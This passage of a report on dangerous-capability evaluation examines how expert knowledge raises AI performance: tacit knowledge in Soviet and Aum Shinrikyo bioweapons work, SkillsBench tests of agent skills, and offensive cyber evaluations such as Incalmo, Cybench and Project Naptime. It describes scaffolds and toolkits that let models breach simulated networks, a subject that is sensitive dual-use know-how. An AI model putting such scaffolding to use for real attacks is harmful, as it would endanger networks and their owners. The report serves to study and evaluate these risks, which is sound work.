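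*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes her best example of a failed transfer, a Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed the weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant still took five years to produce it. A team from the institute had to come and work alongside the plant's staff, and adapting the process to local conditions took three years of experiments. The plant's final product differed from the original. This case comes closer to testing written instructions than the nuclear cases do, because the people who wrote the protocols wanted the plant's staff to succeed and both groups worked for the same government.

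Experience in civilian science did not transfer easily either. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the podcast Hear This Idea (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*) that the leading virologists who staffed a new Soviet institute needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from scientists who already did it. Veterans of the American programme told her they had needed about two decades to feel that they knew enough.

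The way programmes were organised made these problems worse. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, describes an American programme weakened by repeated reorganisation and low priority, and a Soviet one where rigid planning and secrecy led people to fake results. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Secrecy particularly hampers covert groups because it stops members from learning from one another.

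The Soviet programme was inefficient but reportedly produced hundreds of tons of one agent. Missing know-how made the work slow and expensive for a state but did not prevent it. We cannot infer from this case whether it would stop a small group.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also found that weapons scientists misjudged how hard weapons were to make. She asked one Russian veteran whether terrorists could make a particular weapon, and he first said it would be easy. When she had him go through the process stage by stage, he kept adding things they would have to know and people they would have to recruit, and eventually changed his mind. American veterans did the same. Stage-by-stage questions help here for the same reason as in cognitive task analysis, but they can also make a task seem too hard if the expert lists everything his own programme needed when a cruder attempt would need less.

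### What the histories can support

The case histories are a biased sample. Scholars can study only the programmes they know about, and they are less likely to write about a group that followed the documents without difficulty. There have been too few terrorist attempts to estimate a failure rate. Attacks may be rare because few people want to attempt them, so their rarity doesn't show that skill is the obstacle. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

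The histories also predate language models. A physicist puzzled by a paper in 1971 had to telephone the author, whereas a novice with a language model can describe what went wrong and ask it what to try next. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argued in 2014, well before such models were available, that information and communications technology had already worn away some aspects of tacit knowledge. Their position falls between the two sides of the present dispute because they described the erosion as partial.

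Collins found that people who had all the particulars but no working laser could not teach anyone else to build one. This suggests a limit on what a language model can teach, since it has never built anything either. However, a language model has learned from many people's written accounts, including accounts of what went wrong, and no case from the 1970s can show how much difference that makes.

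Relational knowledge also stops being tacit once someone states it. The problem with the laser's wire can be explained in one sentence, and a reader of that sentence no longer needs to visit Canada to learn about it. If most of what the papers lacked was relational knowledge, expert-written guidance could supply much of it, and a model might already have learned it from later publications. Guidance would help much less if the papers lacked manual skill or a team's routines.

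### The dispute over AI and biological weapons

Several recent publications argue that policymakers rely too heavily on the tacit-knowledge barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They rank these skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures take weeks to months, adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but say that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills.

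Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 American degrees awarded in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international bioengineering competition each year, as evidence that these skills are within reach. Most of those people learned from teachers and colleagues in equipped laboratories, which is how Collins and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley say tacit knowledge spreads. The figures are evidence that many people already have basic skills, but not that someone could learn them alone, although Jia and colleagues also mention teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

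In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) consider it a mistake to assume that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge, which they define as hands-on skills "that cannot be easily verbalized". One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. They use this case and earlier attempts to document virological procedures to identify elements of technical success that a model can put into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a test case in virology and judged their guidance accurate.

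The Norwegian case has the same weakness as the histories of failure, because it was chosen for its outcome. It also concerns chemistry, where the materials are not alive. The dialogues show that models could supply explicit instructions, but not that a novice could carry them out. A more limited claim, in a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, is that AI tools can help users troubleshoot and can substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience.

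Those who still think tacit knowledge is a barrier reply that a model's advice is only another document. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that novices cannot tell when the advice is wrong, and that even correct advice has to be adapted to local equipment and materials. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentoring, which reading cannot replace. Ouagrham-Gormley's first point is weaker for models than it was for printed protocols, since a user can report a failure and ask again. But the user still needs some skill to notice the failure and describe it correctly.

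Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also says her opponents define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that somebody could write down. In her account, some of it belongs to individuals who don't know they have it, some to teams, and some to the way an organisation works. The knowledge a team shares tends to disappear when the team breaks up, even if every member finds another job. She also says that AI assessments usually look only at the first of a weapons programme's many stages.

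The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what an attacker has to do. A motivated person could learn routine skills in months, with or without a model, if a dangerous outcome needed nothing more. But if it needs a team that can carry work through many stages, better instructions remove only part of the difficulty. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices and its later reanalysis provide evidence on whether individuals can do the practical work with a model's help, but they don't show whether a group could run a whole programme.

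## Expert-written procedures tested on AI agents

Surgeons, chick sexers and weapons scientists all left out much of what their readers needed. A specialist's notes might add nothing to what an AI agent learned in training, or they might supply the one detail it lacks. In 2026, several research groups tested whether written procedures help agents by giving them the same ordinary professional tasks with and without one.

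Most of these procedures use a format called agent skills, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025. A skill is a folder that contains written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. The agent sees a short description of each skill and can open the full instructions if the skill looks relevant. Because some folders contain code, the experiments test guidance and small tools together.

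### The SkillsBench experiment

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, *SkillsBench*. Each task has human-written instructions, an isolated computer environment with data, a reference solution, and automatic pass-or-fail tests. Most tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. An agent attempts each task twice, once with the instructions alone and once in a fresh copy of the environment with a curated procedure available. Nobody tells the agent which procedure to use. Because only the procedure changes, the difference in pass rates is the elicitation gap.

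The first version appeared in February 2026 and reported 7,308 runs. A later version tested more models.

| | February 2026 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Combinations of model and agent program | 7 | 18 |
| Average gain from curated procedures | 16.2 points | 16.6 points |
| Field with the smallest gain | Software engineering, 4.5 points | Mathematics and operations research, 9.7 points |
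| Field with the largest gain | Healthcare, 51.9 points | Natural science, 28.8 points |
| Tasks with a lower pass rate | 16 | 13 |

The two averages nearly agree, but the same project produced both and many of the tasks overlap, so the second is not an independent replication. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that some tasks have been added, removed or changed, so scores from different releases are not directly comparable. The healthcare figure rested on two tasks, and the later version has no separate healthcare field.

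In the later version, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Li and colleagues also calculate how much of the possible improvement the procedures achieved:

normalized gain = (pass rate with procedure − pass rate without) ÷ (100% − pass rate without)

The procedures removed an average of 25.5% of failures. In natural science, they removed about half, raising the pass rate on 14 tasks from 42.0% to 70.8%.

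In cybersecurity, the pass rate on seven tasks rose from 29.5% to 48.4%, but that average depends on very few tasks. The ten most improved tasks overall include detecting an intrusion, up 81.5 percentage points, and auditing software dependencies, up 59.3. If both belong to the cybersecurity group, as their subjects suggest, their gains add up to about 141 points, more than the total of about 132 for all seven tasks. The other five would therefore have become slightly worse on average. Li and colleagues treat results for fields with fewer than eight tasks as descriptive only.

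Any one of the 13 losses could also easily be due to chance. Each task had 54 runs per condition, three for each of the 18 combinations, and the largest drop was 7.4 points, or four more failures in 54 runs. Still, some of the run logs show how a procedure can hinder the agent. In several tasks, it led the agent to use a more elaborate method than necessary or software that the agent could not debug.

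The gains on individual tasks are far too large to be due to chance. In one task, the agent must identify flooding from river records. Without a procedure, agents improvised their own statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a procedure that named the US Geological Survey's standard method, they passed 68.5% of the time. That method was probably in the models' training data, but they did not choose it on their own. Knowing to use it is close to what Collins called relational knowledge.

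### Shorter procedures and smaller models

Agents gained 19.0 points on the 22 tasks with the shortest procedures and 21.5 points on the next 22. The gain fell to 14.5 points on 38 tasks with longer procedures, and to 0.7 on the five with the longest. Gains were also smaller on tasks with four or more procedures (10.1 points) than on tasks with one to three (18 or 19 points).

Li and colleagues suggest that extra material creates overhead or conflicting advice. That is plausible, but they compared different tasks, not longer and shorter procedures for the same task. Tasks that need long procedures may be harder to help with, and five tasks is a very small sample. They also report that the agents kept only about 8,000 tokens (perhaps 6,000 words) in context and dropped the oldest text first, so a long procedure could push out something the agent still needed. This would matter less with a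 larger context limit.

The finding still complicates the lesson from the surgeons, where researchers aimed for a complete list. An expert who tries to make up for her omissions by writing down everything she knows could produce a worse document for an agent. In the ten most improved tasks, the useful content included the right data source and its quirks, scripts with sensible default settings, and the exact file format the tests required.

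Procedures can also help a weaker model outperform a stronger one that lacks them. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of tasks with procedures, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 passed without them (32.7%). In the same agent program, GLM 5.1 with procedures passed 58.4%, more than GPT-5.5 without them (51.5%). GPT-5.5 still led when both models had procedures, passing 67.3%.

A model needs some ability to use the advice. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest in the comparison, improved only from 16.0% to 20.1%. But *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that weaker models benefited more consistently than stronger ones in a simpler test, where each model gave a single reply and had no tools. Gemma 4 E4B gained 14.2 points on one group of tasks, compared with 3.1 for GPT 5.4.

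A procedure that helps one model may not help another. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks on nine combinations of three models and three agent programs. On 32 of the tasks, the same procedures helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, but in the logs, agents struggled to carry out or adapt the recommended steps.

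### Whether the procedures gave away the answers

The people who wrote the SkillsBench procedures often knew the tasks. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the February version, found that each procedure file it examined was submitted by the same person who wrote the task. One procedure, for comparing hedge fund holdings, came with a script for the same two quarters the task asked about. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the flood task's three procedures together nearly spell out the solution.

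Li and colleagues require contributors to draw on public sources or earlier experience. Automatic checks reject procedures that contain a task's file names, constants or expected outputs. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) nevertheless describes the procedures as "task-seeded", which suggests that they were developed from the tasks themselves.

Agents that had the procedures still failed about half the time, so it would be an overstatement to call the procedures an answer key. Some evidence also suggests that such procedures work on more than one version of a task. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adapted 17 SkillsBench tasks, added three new ones, and made several variants of each with different data, numbers or wording. An agent with human-written procedures passed 74.5% of the variants. The team had checked beforehand that each variant was solvable with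 the procedure, which inflates the figure, but a leaked answer to one version would not have helped with the others. The procedures seem to have given agents a tested method for reaching the answer, written by someone who already had a working solution.

The team's task selection is a bigger problem for the average. In its checklist, the team told contributors that a task should be "significantly easier with Skills", and reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions. The procedures were also unusually good, scoring 10.1 out of 12 on the team's quality scale, against 6.2 for published procedures in general. The 16.6-point average therefore applies to good procedures on tasks chosen partly because procedures make a difference to them, and is not an estimate for professional work as a whole.

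Other features of the selection could push the result in the opposite direction. *SkillsBench Review* points out that automatic tests exclude work that depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a contract clause is enforceable, and suggests that expert guidance might help most with such work. It also argues that offering co-authorship of the paper for contributing a task attracted academics more than practising professionals.

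The baseline agent received no added text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain could come from having more text of any kind, and that they had no control with irrelevant text of the same length. An evaluator would also want to know how much the agent would gain from a procedure that a competent generalist wrote from public documentation. Without that comparison, the results show the value of a good procedure but not how much of the gain required an expert.

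### Finding the right procedure

In SkillsBench a suitable procedure is always at hand, and for that reason *SkillsBench Review* regards the February average as a possible upper bound. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when that help is gradually taken away. They ran 84 of the tasks three times in each of six conditions, using a collection of about 34,000 published procedures. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

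| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Tailored procedures and an order to open them all | 55.4% |
| Tailored procedures, to open if it chose | 51.2% |
| Tailored procedures mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the collection, with the tailored procedures included | 40.1% |
| A search of the collection without them | 38.4% |
| No procedures | 35.4% |

An advantage of 20 points shrank to three. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored 2.0 and 0.8 points below their baselines in the hardest search condition.

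Much of the decline came from agents failing to open useful files. Claude opened all the tailored procedures in only 49% of runs when it had the choice, and in 31% when distracting ones were present. In the search without tailored procedures, it opened anything in only 16% of runs. The 38.4% is therefore a poor measure of how well general procedures work when an agent reads them.

Liu and colleagues then had the agent attempt the task first and rewrite what it had found into a new procedure. Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the tailored procedures, but fell from 38.4% to 37.9% when it did not. The researchers conclude that rewriting makes good material more useful but cannot replace missing knowledge. Their other test used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of general computer tasks with no tailored procedures. Searching and rewriting raised Claude's pass rate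 there from 57.7% to 65.5%, which suggests that published material is sometimes good enough.

### Procedures that models write for themselves

If a model can write a good procedure itself, its user doesn't need an expert to write one. In the February version of SkillsBench, self-written procedures lowered the average pass rate by 1.3 points, and *SkillsBench Review* describes this as confirmation that effective procedures require human expertise. The later version tested three combinations of model and agent program, using one session to write the procedures and a new session to attempt the task with them. The results were 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no procedure.

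Li and colleagues reviewed a dozen of these runs and found problems with the set-up. In ten, the agent apparently never opened the procedures. In another, writing the procedure used up the time for the task. Some files were also misleading. One listed a scanned object's measurements as millimetres, and the agents that followed it got a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000, although the team later changed the test to accept that reading too. These problems don't fully explain the results, because an agent that ignores a file should do about as well as one that never had it. But a test in which agents often didn't read the procedures is weak evidence that models can't write useful ones.

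Zhong and colleagues had six models write procedures and a single agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve tasks with them. They compared several ways of producing a procedure. A model could write it in one go, revise it after trying the task, or question a teacher that had access to the human-written version but did not reveal it.

| Procedure | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| Written in one go | 30.4% |
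| Revised by the model itself | 31.1% |
| Revised with a teacher | 27.5% |
| Written by people | 74.5% |

The self-written procedures tripled the pass rate but closed only about a third of the gap to the human-written ones. The choice of tasks affected the pass rates both without a procedure and with the human-written one, because the team kept only variants on which an agent failed at least half the time without a procedure and succeeded at least once with the human-written one.

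The teacher did not help on average. But in a longer test with one model and one category of office tasks, accuracy kept rising over four rounds with a teacher, whereas it rose briefly and then fell sharply when the model revised alone. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model needs new outside information to keep improving a procedure. That is reasonable, but the evidence comes from one model on a few tasks.

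Part of the human advantage may come from code. A third of the human-written procedures included scripts, whereas almost all the model-written ones contained only instructions. That gap may reflect what the models produced by default more than what they know.

Some systems are much better at writing their own procedures. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that creates, tests and stores its own procedures. On the 47 tasks those procedures covered, the agent scored 85.2% with them, 81.2% with human-written ones and 74.9% with none. Two other agents, Codex and Claude Code, scored one or two points lower with self-written procedures than with human-written ones. The comparison leaves out tasks for which the system had no procedure of its own, so it probably overstates how often the method works. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* also found that model-written procedures often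 beat handcrafted ones in its single-reply test. Whether a human expert is necessary seems to depend on the task and on how the model writes its procedures.

### From professional tasks to dangerous ones

These experiments show that a few pages of instructions, sometimes with a script, can move a model from almost never passing a task to usually passing it. Evaluators who test a model only with a baseline scaffold therefore can't assume that expert guidance would make little difference. They also can't correct for it by adding the average gain of 17 points to a score, because the effect on individual tasks ranged from slightly negative to more than 90 points, and the average depends on how the researchers chose the tasks.

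Which of Liu and colleagues' conditions applies depends on the attacker. A skilled attacker could write a procedure for the job and make sure the agent reads it, so the highest scores best match that case. An unskilled attacker would have to rely on a search or on the model's own attempts. Even a skilled attacker might lack a working solution to check the procedure against, which the SkillsBench contributors had.

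Applying the results to dangerous capabilities also requires assumptions about the tasks. The natural-science tasks involve analysing data on a computer and include no manual laboratory work. The security tasks that Li and colleagues discuss are defensive, such as detecting intrusions and repairing vulnerable software, and nobody tries to stop the agent while it works. A model might also refuse a harmful task, however good the procedure. Expert-built tools for offensive cyber tasks provide more direct evidence on some of these points.

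*SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes how to test procedures written by specialists in biology and materials science, both when the agent is given the right procedure and when it has to choose one from a library. *SkillsBench Review* proposes having one person write the task and another write the procedure from only a general description of the work. Separating these roles in a dangerous-capability test would show how much an expert's general knowledge adds when she hasn't seen the test.

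## Expert-built tools and prompts in cyber evaluations

SkillsBench gave agents procedures for doing a job, but the agents still had to carry out most of the steps themselves. In cybersecurity, researchers have also given models tools that automate much of the task. Four experiments compare how the same models perform on offensive tasks with different amounts of expert help. The measured gains range from about 1 to 85 percentage points, depending on what the experts supplied and how the researchers counted success.

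### The Incalmo experiment

Companies hire specialists called red teams to attack their networks and find weak points. Incalmo, a toolkit built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, lets a language model do this kind of work. The model plans the attack in broad steps, and the toolkit turns each step into actions that its developers prepared in advance.

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested the toolkit on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The goal was to copy out sensitive data in some networks and to take full control of important machines in others. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 on every network with the toolkit, and again with a plain command line and a prompt they had written with a security expert from a leading AI company. The prompt was a strong baseline. In a preliminary round on ten of the networks, it did better than three published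 AI attack systems and an automated tool that uses no language model.

Each set-up had five attempts per network, each limited to 75 minutes. The researchers used the term "critical asset" for each piece of data or machine that the attacker was after.

| Result with Sonnet 4 on 40 networks | Toolkit | Expert-written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one critical asset in any attempt | 37 | 3 |
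| Reached one in all five attempts | 28 | 0 |
| Reached at least half the critical assets across the attempts | 21 | 0 |
| Reached all of them across the attempts | 9 | 0 |

The headline figures of 37 and 3 use a generous definition of success, counting a network if at least one of five attempts succeeds. A system that succeeded in only 40% of its attempts would be expected to pass about 92% of networks (1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92). The toolkit's success rate per attempt was higher, at roughly 75% to 88%. It succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks and in one to four attempts on nine others, for a total of 149 to 176 of its 200 attempts. The prompt succeeded in at most 12 attempts, or 6%. The gap is 85 percentage points by network and at least 68 by attempt.

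The result also holds for models other than Sonnet 4. Singer and colleagues ran ten models with the toolkit on the ten networks from the preliminary round, and each model succeeded on six to nine of them. Anthropic had reported similar results from an earlier version of the experiment, in which six models with the toolkit fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four more. Without the toolkit, only one model had any success, copying a single file from one network. Newer models need the toolkit less. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without it in two of five attempts on one network.

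### Why the prompt added so little

Experts wrote both set-ups, so the presence of expert knowledge can't explain the difference. Two further experiments on smaller sets of networks suggest that the form of that knowledge mattered.

In one experiment, the researchers removed the toolkit's high-level steps but left the models 19 smaller prewritten actions, which mirrored the pieces from which the toolkit built those steps. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. Singer and colleagues report this without a breakdown, so readers can't see how close any of the attempts came. But the result does show that even with correct, ready-made actions, the models needed someone to have grouped those actions into a few large steps. Removing the part of the toolkit that stored information for the models to consult had a smaller effect, with models succeeding on one to five fewer networks.

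In the other experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 planned the attack, and other instances of the same model carried out the steps in place of the prepared code. The attack failed on all three networks the researchers tried when they replaced all the code. When they replaced the code for only one kind of step at a time, it could still succeed on all three, depending on which kind they chose. Sonnet 3.5 could apparently do several of the steps itself, but not a whole attack.

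Singer and colleagues studied how the models failed by examining logs from the expert-prompt runs on the two networks where that set-up had done best. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of the tasks that the models attempted were irrelevant to the goal, and they carried out between 6% and 41% of tasks incorrectly. Pursuing irrelevant tasks was therefore at least as big a problem as making technical mistakes. A short menu of large steps helps with both, because it gives the models fewer chances to pursue irrelevant tasks and the code behind each step already works.

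Another possible reason code conveyed more than the prompt is that a program with a missing step usually fails when somebody runs it, so its developers find the gap and fill it. A prompt can have the same kind of gaps as the surgeons' explanations and still read well. The Incalmo team didn't test whether this was a reason.

The comparison between prompt and toolkit does not isolate the effect of the form in which models receive expert knowledge. The toolkit contains about 8,000 lines of code, which must have taken far more work than the prompt. The researchers also tested only one expert-written prompt on the full set of networks, and a longer prompt, or one based on interviews with several specialists, might have done better. The experiment with the 19 smaller actions is stronger evidence about the effect of form because the models still had much of the same expert work, but in a different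 form.

### What 37 out of 40 measures

The score of 37 measures Sonnet 4 and the toolkit together. Prepared code carried out the technical steps, while the model chose among them and reacted to the results. Citing the score as evidence that Sonnet 4 itself can break into a network of 50 machines credits the model with skills that the toolkit supplied. Most of the failures without the toolkit look real rather than spurious, in METR's terms, because the models had a working command line and a clear goal but still chose irrelevant tasks and made mistakes.

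For an estimate of the threat, it matters less which part produced the result, provided that attackers can get both. Singer and colleagues published their code, so attackers would not have to write it themselves. But Anthropic acknowledges that some of the tools were built with these scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new ones. An attacker who can write those tools already has much of the expertise that an amateur lacks. The result is therefore a better guide to what a skilled attacker, or someone who obtains a finished toolkit from one, could automate than to what a beginner could do with an ordinary AI subscription. For the skilled attacker, the main benefits would be speed and low cost. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and used no more than $15 worth of model access.

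The model's contribution is harder to determine. Caldera, the automated tool in the preliminary round, made little progress without a language model despite having more than 1,000 prepared actions. This suggests that planning matters, but Caldera's actions differ from Incalmo's. A more informative comparison would have used a simple fixed rule to choose among Incalmo's actions. If that rule had succeeded on five of the ten networks, the models' success on six to nine would be much less impressive.

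The toolkit also hides differences between models. On a copy of the network that attackers breached at the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017, the small model Haiku 3.5 took data from 25 databases with the toolkit, while the larger Sonnet 4 took a single file with the expert prompt. Nearly all models do well with the toolkit, so a developer would learn little from testing with it about whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. The test would show that even a weak model is useful to someone with the right tools, which can help the developer decide whether restricting only the strongest models is enough.

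The same team built the toolkit and the networks, and designed the toolkit after studying how other systems failed on ten of them. The other 30 networks provide some protection against overfitting. No model with the toolkit succeeded on more than nine of the first ten, so Sonnet 4 must have succeeded on at least 28 of the remaining 30. A program also generated the layouts of 30 of the networks, so the developers probably did not tune the toolkit to each one. But the researchers chose which kinds of weakness the networks could contain, and all were publicly known. The score would have been lower if they had included weaknesses for which the toolkit had no prepared action.

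The networks also had no defenders, so the test did not penalize noisy automated attacks that a company's security staff might notice and block. The researchers had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models and GPT-5 because safeguards on the company's public service stopped the models from carrying out attacks. An attacker using that service would have faced the same safeguards.

### Two weeks of work on one scaffold

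Evaluators often have to decide whether another few weeks of work on a scaffold would change their conclusions. The AI Security Institute's two-week experiment measured the gain from a known amount of work. The institute compared its improved scaffold with its previous best one, using the same unnamed leading model. It ran the new scaffold 15 times and the old one 10 times, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, or close to two million words, per attempt. The chart in its report shows a gain of 9.8 percentage points.

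The improvement looks larger when measured in tokens saved. In the same experiment, the new scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the old one needed, roughly an eightfold saving. The 9.8-point gain is the relevant figure for someone who wants as many successes as possible on a fixed budget, while the eightfold saving is relevant to someone who needs a certain success rate and wants to use as few tokens as possible.

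The institute's account is inconsistent about which tasks it scored. In the main text and a chart label, the gain is on the cyber "development set", which normally means the tasks that developers use while making changes. According to the caption, however, the two weeks of experiments used "a separate development task set", which implies that the scored tasks were different. If the institute scored the scaffold on the tasks it had used for tuning, some of the 9.8-point gain may come from changes that wouldn't help on new tasks. If the scored tasks were new to the scaffold, the figure is a fair estimate of what two weeks' work achieved.

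Other features of the experiment could make the figure underestimate the full elicitation gap. The old scaffold came from earlier work, and the comparison leaves out any gains that work had already made over a plain set-up. A larger token budget might also change the result. In another set of cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution to its results from the model's.

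The gain was far smaller than Incalmo's, but the two results are compatible. The institute's changes still left the technical work to the model. Some of the instructions it added came from a public catalogue of attack patterns, and adding those takes much less expert work than writing and testing thousands of lines of code.

### Expert hints in Cybench

An earlier experiment isolated a simpler kind of help, an expert's breakdown of the problem. For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional competitions and, for each task, wrote a series of questions, called subtasks, that lead towards the solution. In the guided condition, an agent answers these questions one at a time, and the last answer is always the flag. In the unguided condition, it gets only the original task. The agent has to find the same flag in both conditions, so the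 difference in results shows how much the breakdown helps.

The questions divide up the work, but they can also contain hints. In Zhang and colleagues' published example, the wording of the third question gives away the answer to the second. GPT-4o got the second question wrong but still found the flag.

With one attempt at each task, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved without hints, out of 40 | Tasks solved with hints, out of 40 |
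|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22b | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 |
| All models | 31 of 320 | 35 of 320 |

The hints produced four more successes in 320 attempts, a gain of just over one percentage point. Four models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Most of these changes amount to a single task and could easily be due to chance.

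Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each task in four general-purpose scaffolds, and counted the best attempt. The hints didn't lower the score in any of the eight combinations of model and scaffold, and total successes rose from 51 to 64 out of 320, or about four percentage points. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with them Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken just over two hours.

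The two conditions had different action budgets. An unguided agent could take 15 actions, while a guided one could take five per question, or up to 25 on a task with five questions, like the published example. The extra actions should have raised the guided scores, so the true effect of the hints may have been even smaller. However, the agents kept only their last three exchanges in memory, and some may have lost what they learned from earlier questions.

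The models often identified the right steps but could not complete the task. With hints, o1-preview answered 47% of the intermediate and final questions correctly but found only 10% of the flags. On the hardest task, the questions pointed to the required method, but no model managed to carry it out. As with Incalmo's expert prompt, advice about what to do next was of limited use to models that could not do it.

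The choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the hints, and its effect depended on the model. More flexible access to the command line raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score from seven tasks to eight, but lowered GPT-4o's from seven to four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra options also complicated the agent's job.

### Project Naptime

The most widely quoted gain from expert-built tools is probably the twentyfold improvement that Glazunov and Brand (2024) reported. They belong to Project Zero, Google's team of specialists who look for security flaws in software. Earlier that year, Meta had published CyberSecEval 2, a test in which models try to make small programs misbehave. CyberSecEval 2 concluded that language models were not very good at this. Glazunov and Brand thought the test was unrealistically hard because a model had to read a program and reply with only its answer,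 without writing out its reasoning or trying anything out.

Their system, Project Naptime, gave models room to reason, tools modelled on those of a human researcher, and an automatic check on each solution. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 in one category of tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 in another. But the old scores came from single attempts, while the new ones counted the best of up to 20. Glazunov and Brand also ran the original prompt several times, which makes a fairer comparison possible. These are their results for GPT-4 Turbo:

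| Category | Attempts | Original prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Buffer overflow | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 20 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Advanced, with an unintended easy solution removed | 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Advanced, with an unintended easy solution removed | 20 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Naptime's gain remains under the fairer comparison in the buffer overflow category, but most of it disappears in the advanced category when the model has only one attempt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in the advanced category under the original conditions. More reliable crash detection alone doubled that to 0.32, and Naptime then added 0.04. The large rise came from combining Naptime with repeated attempts. Going from one attempt to 20 added 0.10 with the original prompt and 0.40 with Naptime, presumably because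 an agent that can test its ideas makes better use of each new attempt.

Some of the generated programs contained a shallow fault that models could trigger without solving the intended problem. Removing this fault lowered the scores further, and Gemini 1.5 Pro then did slightly worse on a single attempt with Naptime (0.22) than with the original prompt (0.27). Glazunov and Brand observed that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a complicated set of tools, and that smaller models struggled to use them reliably.

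Adding one sentence to the prompt for the buffer overflow tasks had a much larger effect. The original prompt did not mention that the solution required exploiting a flaw in the program. Stating this raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts. A clearer prompt can therefore help a great deal when a model has the necessary skill but has misunderstood the task. Whether this counts as expert guidance is debatable, since a complete task description would have included the sentence from the start.

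Naptime provided tools built with expertise, but it also lifted a ban on reasoning that no attacker would impose on himself. The overall results don't show how much each change contributed. However, they show that the original test, published as evidence that models were weak, was partly measuring the effect of its own restrictions.

Glazunov and Brand did not think their system was close to replacing a human researcher. In their view, much of security research is finding the right place to look in a large program, and that part was already done in the test tasks. Still, the project, which Google had renamed Big Sleep by November 2024, soon produced a result outside the test. Willison (2024) described how the system, then based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unknown flaw in the database software SQLite. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

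### Tests that models have outgrown

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of Cybench in 2024. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.5 later averaged 89% on a single attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both reached 100%. Anthropic considers the test saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between leading models. It also can't reveal an elicitation gap in models that score 100%, because expert help can't raise their scores.

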